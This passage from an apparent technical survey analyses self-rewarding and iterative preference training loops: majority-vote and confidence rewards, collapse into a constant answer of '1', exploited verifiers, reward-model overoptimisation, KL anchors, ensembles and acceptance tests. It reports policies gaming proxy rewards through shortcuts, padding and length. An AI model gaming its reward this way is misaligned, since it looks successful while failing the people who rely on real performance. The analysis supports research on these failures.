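F_T is the share of prompts for which the final policy assigns its most likely output a probability of at most 1 − δ. On the right, c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run assigns to its own most likely output for any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely output and the next most likely one.

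Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a poor starting model fades, because B_T, the term with κ₀, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so that model's most likely output has a probability of at least c on every prompt, and κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. B_T is therefore never larger than A, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. An unconfident starting model also makes c small, so its influence remains in the bound however many rounds follow.

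Under the exact update, low confidence fades because repeated squaring drives every κ towards 1, as long as each prompt has a single most likely output. But that output always remains the one the starting model found most likely.

The theorem therefore proves that the policy concentrates on its own most probable answer, which Fu and colleagues call "optimal". This raises true reward only where that answer is good, and the true reward does not enter the bound. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are not aimed at any outside preference, yet they present the result as an explanation of improved alignment.

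### Two questions

Suppose a policy faces two questions, each with one right answer and one wrong one. It answers the first correctly 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. In each round, the reward for an answer is the policy's own log-probability of it, with β = 1, and training is exact.

| Round | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Mean accuracy | Expected proxy reward | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
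| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50% | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 50% | −0.62 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 50% | −0.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 50% | −0.16 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward and the condition number both improve every round, and they are the only measures a developer without the right answers could track. But mean accuracy stays at 50%, because the policy converges to the right answer on one question and the wrong answer on the other.

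Majority voting leads to the same result. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers when those answers aren't provided. An exact round of training on majority votes multiplies the odds of the winning answer by exp(1/β). The paper proves that if the winning answer never changes and keeps gaining probability, the policy ends up producing only outputs that reach the starting policy's majority answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

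Final accuracy is then the share of questions on which the starting policy's most common answer is right. The gain is that share minus the starting policy's average accuracy. It is zero in the example, but it can be negative. If the policy had answered the second question correctly 45% of the time instead of 40%, mean accuracy would have fallen from 52.5% to 50%. If the second question had six wrong answers with 10% each instead of one with 60%, mean accuracy would have risen from 50% to 100%.

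This limit also means that a developer could match the trained policy's accuracy by sampling the original policy many times and taking a vote, though this would take more compute per question. Shafayat and colleagues tested something close to this by training a model on a test's unlabelled questions and then voting over its answers. This beat voting over the original model's answers, but by a limited margin.

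With few samples, the winning answer can change from one vote to the next. A vote over eight samples on the first question, with ties broken at random, picks the wrong answer 29% of the time, and a vote over 32 samples does so 13% of the time. He and colleagues avoided this noise in a check on four mathematics problems by drawing 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

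They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Rise and fall

If each question were separate, as this theory assumes, accuracy would level off at the starting policy's majority-vote accuracy. In practice, accuracy often rises and then collapses.

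Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and every solution that reached the most common answer to its problem earned a reward of 1. In separate runs, they trained the same model on the correct answers. They then tested both versions on three sets of competition problems outside the training data.

On two training sets, training on answers chosen by voting worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, test accuracy roughly doubled and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. The peak was three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen little more than half of the problems once by then. Accuracy then collapsed, while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the original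 model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1.

Lin reported a collapse under an outside grader, so falling accuracy alone would not show that self-judging was at fault. But in this experiment, the model trained on correct answers kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed when trained on votes from DAPO.

The reward allows this outcome because a solution scores 1 whenever it agrees with the others. A policy that always gives the answer "1" therefore receives the highest possible reward, as does a policy that solves every problem. Which policy training produces depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is relatively easy to learn when problems are hard.

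#### Five rewards, many settings

He and colleagues checked whether a different reward or better tuning could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model, on DAPO with five rewards:

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
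| Probability | A high probability for the whole output | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

Rewarding the probability of a whole output favours short outputs. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token output has a probability of 35% and a twenty-token output has 12%. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding, because once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is almost certain and raises the average.

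He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all eventually led to it. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the pattern may reflect a fundamental limit. However, they tuned these settings on only one small model and one dataset, and in other runs the timing varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps when trained on majority votes, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs did not collapse during the run.

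He and colleagues propose using the timing of this collapse to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Among seven models, those that collapsed later when trained on majority votes also tended to gain more from training on correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They date the collapse to the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from the correct answers, so a developer needs those answers to run the test, although He and colleagues say it requires none.

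#### Judging from a second view

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents three versions of a method meant to make the shortcut harder to take. In the first, a larger model rewords each question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. In the second, the votes come from a teacher whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the policy's own. The third combines the first two.

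Training on self-certainty, entropy or ordinary majority votes collapsed on both monitored datasets, MATH and a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. Version I collapsed only on DAPO, and version II remained stable on both. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on four mathematics tests after training on DAPO.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
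| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% | 35.4% | 8.9% |
| Entropy | 76.6% | 82.8% | 43.4% | 12.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Version I | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Version II | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Version III | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

The teacher helps by changing more slowly than the policy. At each step it keeps between 99% and 99.99% of its old parameters, and this share rises during training. After 300 steps, about the length of the plotted runs, the original model would still make up roughly a fifth of the teacher's average. A shortcut the policy just discovered therefore has little immediate effect on the votes.

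However, these runs show that a slow teacher delays collapse, not that it prevents collapse, because a moving average eventually follows the policy. These runs covered about 38,000 prompts, counting repeats, while the most stable run of He and colleagues covered about 64,000 before it collapsed.

### Why accuracy rises at first

Some of the early gain comes from the difference between majority-vote accuracy and single-sample accuracy. But accuracy can rise even when the votes are wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and trained the model on its own majority votes. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was correct, yet accuracy improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

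These gains can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. One explanation, which He and colleagues cite from earlier research, is that models first learn to present answers in the expected format. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71% of the competition problems in MATH500 but only 26% of the much easier school problems in GSM8K. It probably lost many points there because the checking program couldn't read its answers. If so, the jump to 92% is weak evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

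He and colleagues suggest instead that greater confidence can carry over from one problem to another. After they trained the model on six problems it mostly got wrong, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems whose answers had become correct when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable tests.

### What delays the collapse

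#### Fewer prompts

Training on a small set of problems appears to make collapse much less likely. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

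Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. The evidence for this is fairly weak. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and only about twice that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. With few problems, the samples soon agree on every one, so all the rewards in a group are equal and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, so training continues to push them towards agreement.

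This makes the method safer for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of questions than for general training. The same mechanism also limits the benefit, because the model stops learning once its answers agree with each other.

#### Easier prompts

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, selecting problems either by how often the original model was right or by how often its samples agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, about as many steps as one pass through the full set. The proxy reward quickly reached about 0.9, so there was again little disagreement left to drive training.

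Choosing problems by agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can't distinguish agreement on a correct answer from agreement on a wrong one. In the two-question example, the most common answer has a 60% share on both questions, so this filter would keep both or remove both. A filter based on correctness would keep only the first question. Training on that question alone would raise mean accuracy from 50% to 70% if the policy's answers to the other question didn't change.

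In some self-play systems, one copy of a model proposes problems and another solves them. He and colleagues describe one such system, R-Zero, which rewards the proposer when the solver is about 50% confident. This keeps the solver's samples varied, so training has differences to learn from. But when the solver has only two candidate answers and is split evenly between them, the majority vote is random. Choosing better problems therefore cannot replace a reward that depends on the right answer. Absolute Zero, another self-play system, gets such a reward by running programs and checking the results.

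#### Labels from a fixed model

If votes from a changing policy cause the trouble, a developer can collect the votes once, before training starts. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's votes this way, and training became much more stable, with peak performance similar to that of ordinary voting. The policy can no longer earn a reward by answering 1 to every problem, because the fixed labels differ between problems.

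But fixed labels keep the original model's mistakes and cannot improve as the model does. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating their teacher, the accuracy of DAPO-trained models fell slightly on most tests. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, fell from 80.6% to 78.0% on MATH500 and from 94.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K.

Fixed labels also don't protect against excessive training on the same samples. In an extreme test, He and colleagues collected one set of outputs and votes for 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates without drawing any new outputs. The model's answers to each training problem became completely consistent with one another, but its accuracy on three separate tests dropped to zero.

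#### Rewards for exploration

A developer can also reward the policy for keeping its outputs varied. Suppose the objective includes an *entropy bonus*, τ times the policy's entropy, which is highest when all outputs are equally probable. With log-probability as the reward, an exact round then gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{(1+\beta)/(\tau+\beta)}$$

If τ is below 1, the exponent is still above 1, and the policy concentrates more slowly. In the two-question example with β = 1 and τ = 0.5, the preferred answers take seven rounds instead of three to pass 95%. At τ = 1 the policy doesn't change, and above 1 it spreads out until all answers are equally likely.

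With majority votes, the reward is at most 1, so any positive bonus keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one answer. The odds of the winning answer settle at exp(1/τ) to one, which gives it a probability of 88% when τ is 0.5. The bonus doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so mean accuracy stays at 50% in every case. The bonus helps by keeping the less common answers available in case a better signal arrives later.

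It also matters which kind of variety a bonus rewards. After the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, the model wrote nearly random text before giving its fixed answer. A bonus for varied tokens would have rewarded that text. A bonus for varied final answers would have counteracted the collapse, but it would also have penalised the model when its samples agreed on a correct answer.

#### Answers that are easy to check

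Self-judging is more promising when the model can check an answer more reliably than it can find one. He et al. tested this by training models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. The model wrote a solution, then judged in words whether it was correct, and this judgement was the reward. Two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reached higher accuracy this way than with a confidence reward.

The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the verifier. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A judge that is right only slightly more than half the time can still help if it favours correct solutions overall.

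The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two grading prompts. An instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. He and colleagues classify this method as an external reward because checking the arithmetic doesn't depend on the policy's confidence. But the policy did the checking, with no calculator to correct its mistakes. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because basic arithmetic is enough to verify a solution completely.

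## Anchors, cautious scoring and tests before accepting an update

Developers can make a training loop with an imperfect scorer safer by holding the policy near one whose outputs they know, lowering the scores of doubtful outputs, or keeping the old policy until outside evidence shows that the new one is better. Each safeguard also blocks some real improvement.

### Fixed and moving anchors

Without a penalty, a loop relies on the scores being accurate wherever the policy goes. A KL penalty towards an *anchor* policy relaxes this, because the scores then need to be accurate only near the anchor. The anchor can be the starting policy or the policy from the previous round. With exact training, T rounds end at

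$$\text{fixed anchor: } \pi_T \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\big(\hat r_T/\beta\big) \qquad \text{moving anchor: } \pi_T \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\big((\hat r_1 + \dots + \hat r_T)/\beta\big)$$

where r̂_t is the reward model in round t. With a fixed anchor, only the latest reward model matters, so the policy doesn't inherit the mistakes of earlier ones. With a moving anchor, the scores add up. T rounds then amount to a single round that uses the average of all T reward models and a penalty coefficient T times smaller.

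Suppose the reward model gives 8 to D, which is worthless, and 4 to C, the best output, and training maximises the expected logarithm of the score with a KL coefficient of 1/2. One round raises true reward from 1.56 to 2.26. If the anchor stays at the starting policy, further rounds change nothing. If the anchor moves to the latest policy after each round, true reward drops to 1.47 in the second round and 0.50 in the third. But if every score were correct, the fixed anchor would stop true reward at 2.70, although C is worth 4.

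Small limits on each round can add up to a large total shift. Suppose the lengths of an assistant's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, and each round adds 14 words to the average. The KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one is only 0.01 nats. After 20 rounds, the average has grown by 280 words and the policy is about 4 nats from where it started, 400 times the divergence from one round. When a policy like this moves steadily in one direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds. A developer who limits each step therefore needs to track the total distance from the starting policy too. Restarting every round from the original policy, as in Wolf and colleagues' most reliable variant, also prevents this build-up.

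### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also analyse an anchor made of data. In each round, people's picks make up a share λ/(1 + λ) of the training data, and samples from a reference distribution make up the rest. If the loop starts at the reference distribution, their Theorem 2.3 gives, for every later round,

$$E_t[e^r] \;\ge\; E_{\text{ref}}[e^r] + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

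The samples people pick are on average at least as good as those of the policy that produced them. So if that policy is no worse than the reference, a mixture of picks and reference samples is also no worse than the reference. The same argument works for the average of r itself. However, the theorem guarantees only that reward does not fall below its starting level, so reward could still fall from one round to the next. The theorem also assumes that people choose by the true reward.

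Wei and Zhang drop that assumption. In their Lemma 3.4, a constant share φ of the picks follows a different reward r̃, and the loop starts at the real data, so that

$$E_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; E_{\text{data}}[e^r] + \varphi\,(1+\lambda)\left(1 - \Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^{t}\right)\mathrm{Cov}_{\min}$$

Cov_min is the lowest covariance between e^r and e^r̃ in any round so far. If it is negative, the guaranteed floor lies below the starting level, and Wei and Zhang conclude that real data alone are not a sufficient defence. (If it is positive, the printed floor can exceed the highest possible reward, the same fault as in their bound for a loop without real data.)

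A floor below the starting level doesn't prove that reward will fall that far, but the four-output example shows that it can. Suppose half the training data come from the starting policy and the other half are selected using the scores that overrate D. True reward rises from 1.56 to 1.85 in two rounds, falls below its starting level in the fifth, and settles at about 1.10. The data from the starting policy limit the damage, since without them true reward ends at zero. With correct scores, they would also limit the benefit, because true reward would settle at about 2.30 and never approach 4.

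Adding more reference data protects against any scorer, however bad. Picking one of K candidates can make an output at most K times as probable among the picks. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), mixing in reference data therefore keeps every output's probability below 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times its starting value in every round. This implies Ferbach and colleagues' Theorem 2.4, which limits the KL divergence from the reference to the logarithm of that factor. With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, the factor is 2.5. This would cap D at 2.5% of outputs, but it would also cap C at 22.5% and require five sixths of the training data to come from the reference.

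### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

A KL penalty can fail if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the probability that an output's score is more than t points too high is 1/t³, and these overscored outputs are no better than average. A policy can then raise its expected score by about one point, with no gain in true reward, by producing outputs overscored by 100 points one time in a hundred, or by 1,000 points one time in a thousand, and so on.

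| Error in the score | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

The larger the errors, the less KL divergence the policy needs to exploit them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, some policy has an expected score above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. If true reward has lighter tails, its average under such a policy can end up no higher than at the start. Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't help, since the divergence can be arbitrarily small.

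If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, producing outputs with errors of 10 a tenth of the time also adds about one point, but it takes a much larger KL divergence, about 5 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true reward.

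They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. For 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched directly for high-scoring texts. Training a policy to produce the best of these 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. These results suggest that the KL penalty's weakness was not a practical problem for these two models, though the researchers did not measure the errors in the scores directly. Their theorem also shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them. The researchers note that a bounded reward function rules out the failure.

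Huang and colleagues add a χ² term to the KL penalty, so the penalty for favouring outputs with large errors is no longer small, as the last column of the table shows. This works when the errors have finite variance. If the probability of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and even the χ² penalty would shrink towards zero as t grew.

The χ² penalty limits rare outputs just as tightly when they are genuinely good. If it caps every output at about eleven times its starting probability, an excellent output that starts at one in a million can reach only about 11 in a million. If the developer moves the anchor every round, the caps multiply, so six rounds that each allow an elevenfold increase allow more than a millionfold increase in total.

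### Scoring with several reward models

Cautious scoring avoids relying on a high score from a single reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores for each output in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest score (*worst-case optimisation*), and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance.

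Suppose four of the five models give D a score of 8 and one gives it 1. The average is 6.6, well above C's 4, so the loop would still favour D. Using the lowest score (1) or the average minus half the variance (2.68) would put D below C. But if all five models made the same mistake and scored D at 8, all three rules would return 8.

Using the lowest score can also rank a good output too low. If the five models score C at 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1.5, its worst-case score is 1.5, which is below B's correct score of 2, so the loop would converge on B. The variance rule gives C a score of 3, so C still ranks above B.

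Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter gold model as a stand-in for the true reward and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 candidates, the worst-case and variance rules did not lead to overoptimisation, but the average did when labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

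The two cautious rules did less well under PPO, where they reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance, so an ensemble can allow a weaker anchor.

Later results have been less encouraging for loops that retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues gained less from combining old reward models than from pooling the models' training data. Each member of their ensembles came from a different round and had seen different comparisons, whereas all the members of Coste and colleagues' ensemble learned from the same comparisons. Members trained on the same comparisons may overrate the same unfamiliar outputs, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

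### Accepting an update only on evidence

Anchors and cautious scoring limit the damage from bad scores, but they can't show whether a particular update raised the true reward. Developers need an acceptance test for that. The method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) keeps the old policy unless the data show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the new one is better. When training runs in a loop, each update has to be tested on fresh evidence from outside the loop. If the model that supplied the training scores also judges the test, a pass shows only that the proxy reward has risen.

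Suppose both policies answer a set of new prompts, and people who gave no training labels choose the better answer to each. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that is no better, and an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of accepting one that truly wins a share p of comparisons. The number of independent comparisons required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{\tfrac12 z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - \tfrac12}\right)^2$$

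where z_α = 1.645 and z_power = 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to a 5% error rate and 80% power. For p = 0.53, the answer is about 1,700, and the new policy passes if it wins at least 52% of them. Comparisons are independent only if they use different prompts. Asking three people about the same two answers gives a more reliable verdict on those answers but doesn't count as three comparisons.

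In a loop, the error rate has to cover all the rounds. If ten updates are all worthless and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 40%. Splitting the 5% equally across the ten rounds allows each a 0.5% error rate, which raises z_α to 2.576 and the requirement to about 3,200 comparisons per round, or 32,000 in total.

This safeguard slows improvement. One in five updates with a true win rate of 53% will fail the test, as will most updates that are only slightly better than the old policy. Detecting a 51% win rate with the same power in a single round would take about 15,500 comparisons. A win-rate test can also miss cycles, in which each policy beats the last while expected reward stays the same. Comparing the new policy with the starting policy as well makes a cycle easier to notice, and having people rate the answers on a numerical scale tests expected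 reward more directly.

#### Reusing one test set

These figures assume new prompts in every round. Developers often reuse a test set and try several candidates on it. Suppose 20 candidates, all exactly as good as the old policy, each go through the 1,700-comparison test. If their results vary independently, the best one will appear to win about 52.3% of the time on average, which is enough to pass. The probability that at least one passes is 64%.

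Reusing the test set over many rounds also lets earlier test results influence later policies. A policy that passed partly because it happened to suit the test prompts becomes the starting point for the next round, and its successors may inherit that advantage. In this way the test set gradually becomes another proxy that the loop optimises.

The developer can reduce this problem by learning only whether each candidate passed. The first round then has one possible candidate, the second has two, the third has four, and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten rounds. Splitting the 5% among all of them takes about 6,200 comparisons per round. The developer could then reuse the same 6,200 prompts every round instead of finding 32,000 new ones, though people would still have to judge new answers each time. This argument fails if the developer sees exact win rates or reads the failed answers, because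 there are then far too many possible candidates.

### A published claim of monotonic improvement

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, claim that their method, DNO, "enjoys monotonic improvement across iterations". It treats training as a game between policies. The reward of an output, r_t, is the probability that a judge prefers it to an output of the current policy. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that the judge prefers an output of π to one of π′. The exact update maximises

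$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

where η is the penalty coefficient. Leaving the policy unchanged gives exactly 1/2, because a policy ties with itself. The best policy must do at least as well, so

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This proves only that each new policy beats the previous one according to the judge used for training. Expected true reward may not rise, because cycles are possible and the judge can be wrong. The anchor also moves every round, so nothing in the update limits the total shift.

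In practice, Rosset and colleagues ran an approximation of this update. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the policy, had a judge grade them alongside an answer from a stronger model, and trained the policy with a DPO-style loss on pairs with clearly different grades. They then selected the policy from whichever round scored best on validation data. This is a sensible way to choose a model for release, but it would be unnecessary if every round were certain to improve on the last.

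GPT-4-Turbo served as the stronger model, writing answers and grading the training data. It was also the opponent and the judge on the main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. The main experiments ran for three rounds. The table shows a larger experiment, which used about ten times as many prompts and ran for six rounds. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate that adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench is a separate test of 80 questions, scored out of ten.

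| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.99% | 10.76% | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 10.67% | 8.96% | 6.53 | 2,795 |
| 2 | 16.94% | 14.61% | 7.42 | 2,782 |
| 3 | 26.74% | 21.81% | 7.21 | 2,539 |
| 4 | 29.08% | 22.93% | 7.24 | 3,033 |
| 5 | 34.98% | 32.06% | 6.75 | 2,856 |
| 6 | 34.38% | 33.05% | 6.97 | 2,683 |

None of the three quality measures rose in every round. The length-controlled win rate fell in the first round, the ordinary win rate fell slightly in the last, and the MT-Bench score fell in three of the six. Some of these dips are small enough to be noise. The overall rise in win rate is far too large to be noise, and most of it remains after the length adjustment, so the run supports the weaker claim that the policy stayed better than it was at the start, in GPT-4-Turbo's judgement. MT-Bench gives much less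 support, since its final score is barely above its initial score.

Rosset and colleagues controlled for length when they measured the results, but they write that they wish they had been better equipped to control it in training. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell in each of their three rounds, from 63.5% to 54.2% overall, a drop that wouldn't show up in a preference judge's ratings. The average over six benchmarks rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

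In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently re-implemented the practical version and state that it does not have the exact version's guarantees. They ran three rounds on two small models. GPT-4o supplied the stronger answers and also served as the grader, the judge and one of two opponents. Against GPT-4o, the length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 31.7% to 45.3% for a Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a Mistral model. Against an older GPT-4, the Mistral model's win rate fell in the last round. By then its answers had grown to more than five times their original length, and Tsai and colleagues have not checked that the length adjustment works for answers this long.

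GPT-4o both graded the training answers and judged the results, which may explain part of the gains. When Llama 3.1 70B graded the training answers instead, the Llama model kept only 62% of its improvement against GPT-4o. Either GPT-4o was the better grader, or as a judge it favoured a model trained on its own grades, and the experiment can't separate the two. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They tried two learning rates early in each run and kept the better one, and they acknowledge that the reported scores are optimistic if the same test guided that choice. The two learning rates produced win rates 5 to 10 points apart, a larger difference than the model's gain in some rounds.

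Both papers measure win rates against fixed opponents. These win rates are useful for tracking progress, but they don't measure whether each policy beats its predecessor, which is what the proof concerns. To test that over six rounds, a developer would have to compare each policy with the one before it, using a judge that had no part in training. If the six tests shared a 5% error rate, each would need about 2,900 fresh comparisons to detect a 53% win rate with 80% power. With 805 comparisons, each could reliably detect only win rates of about 56% or more.
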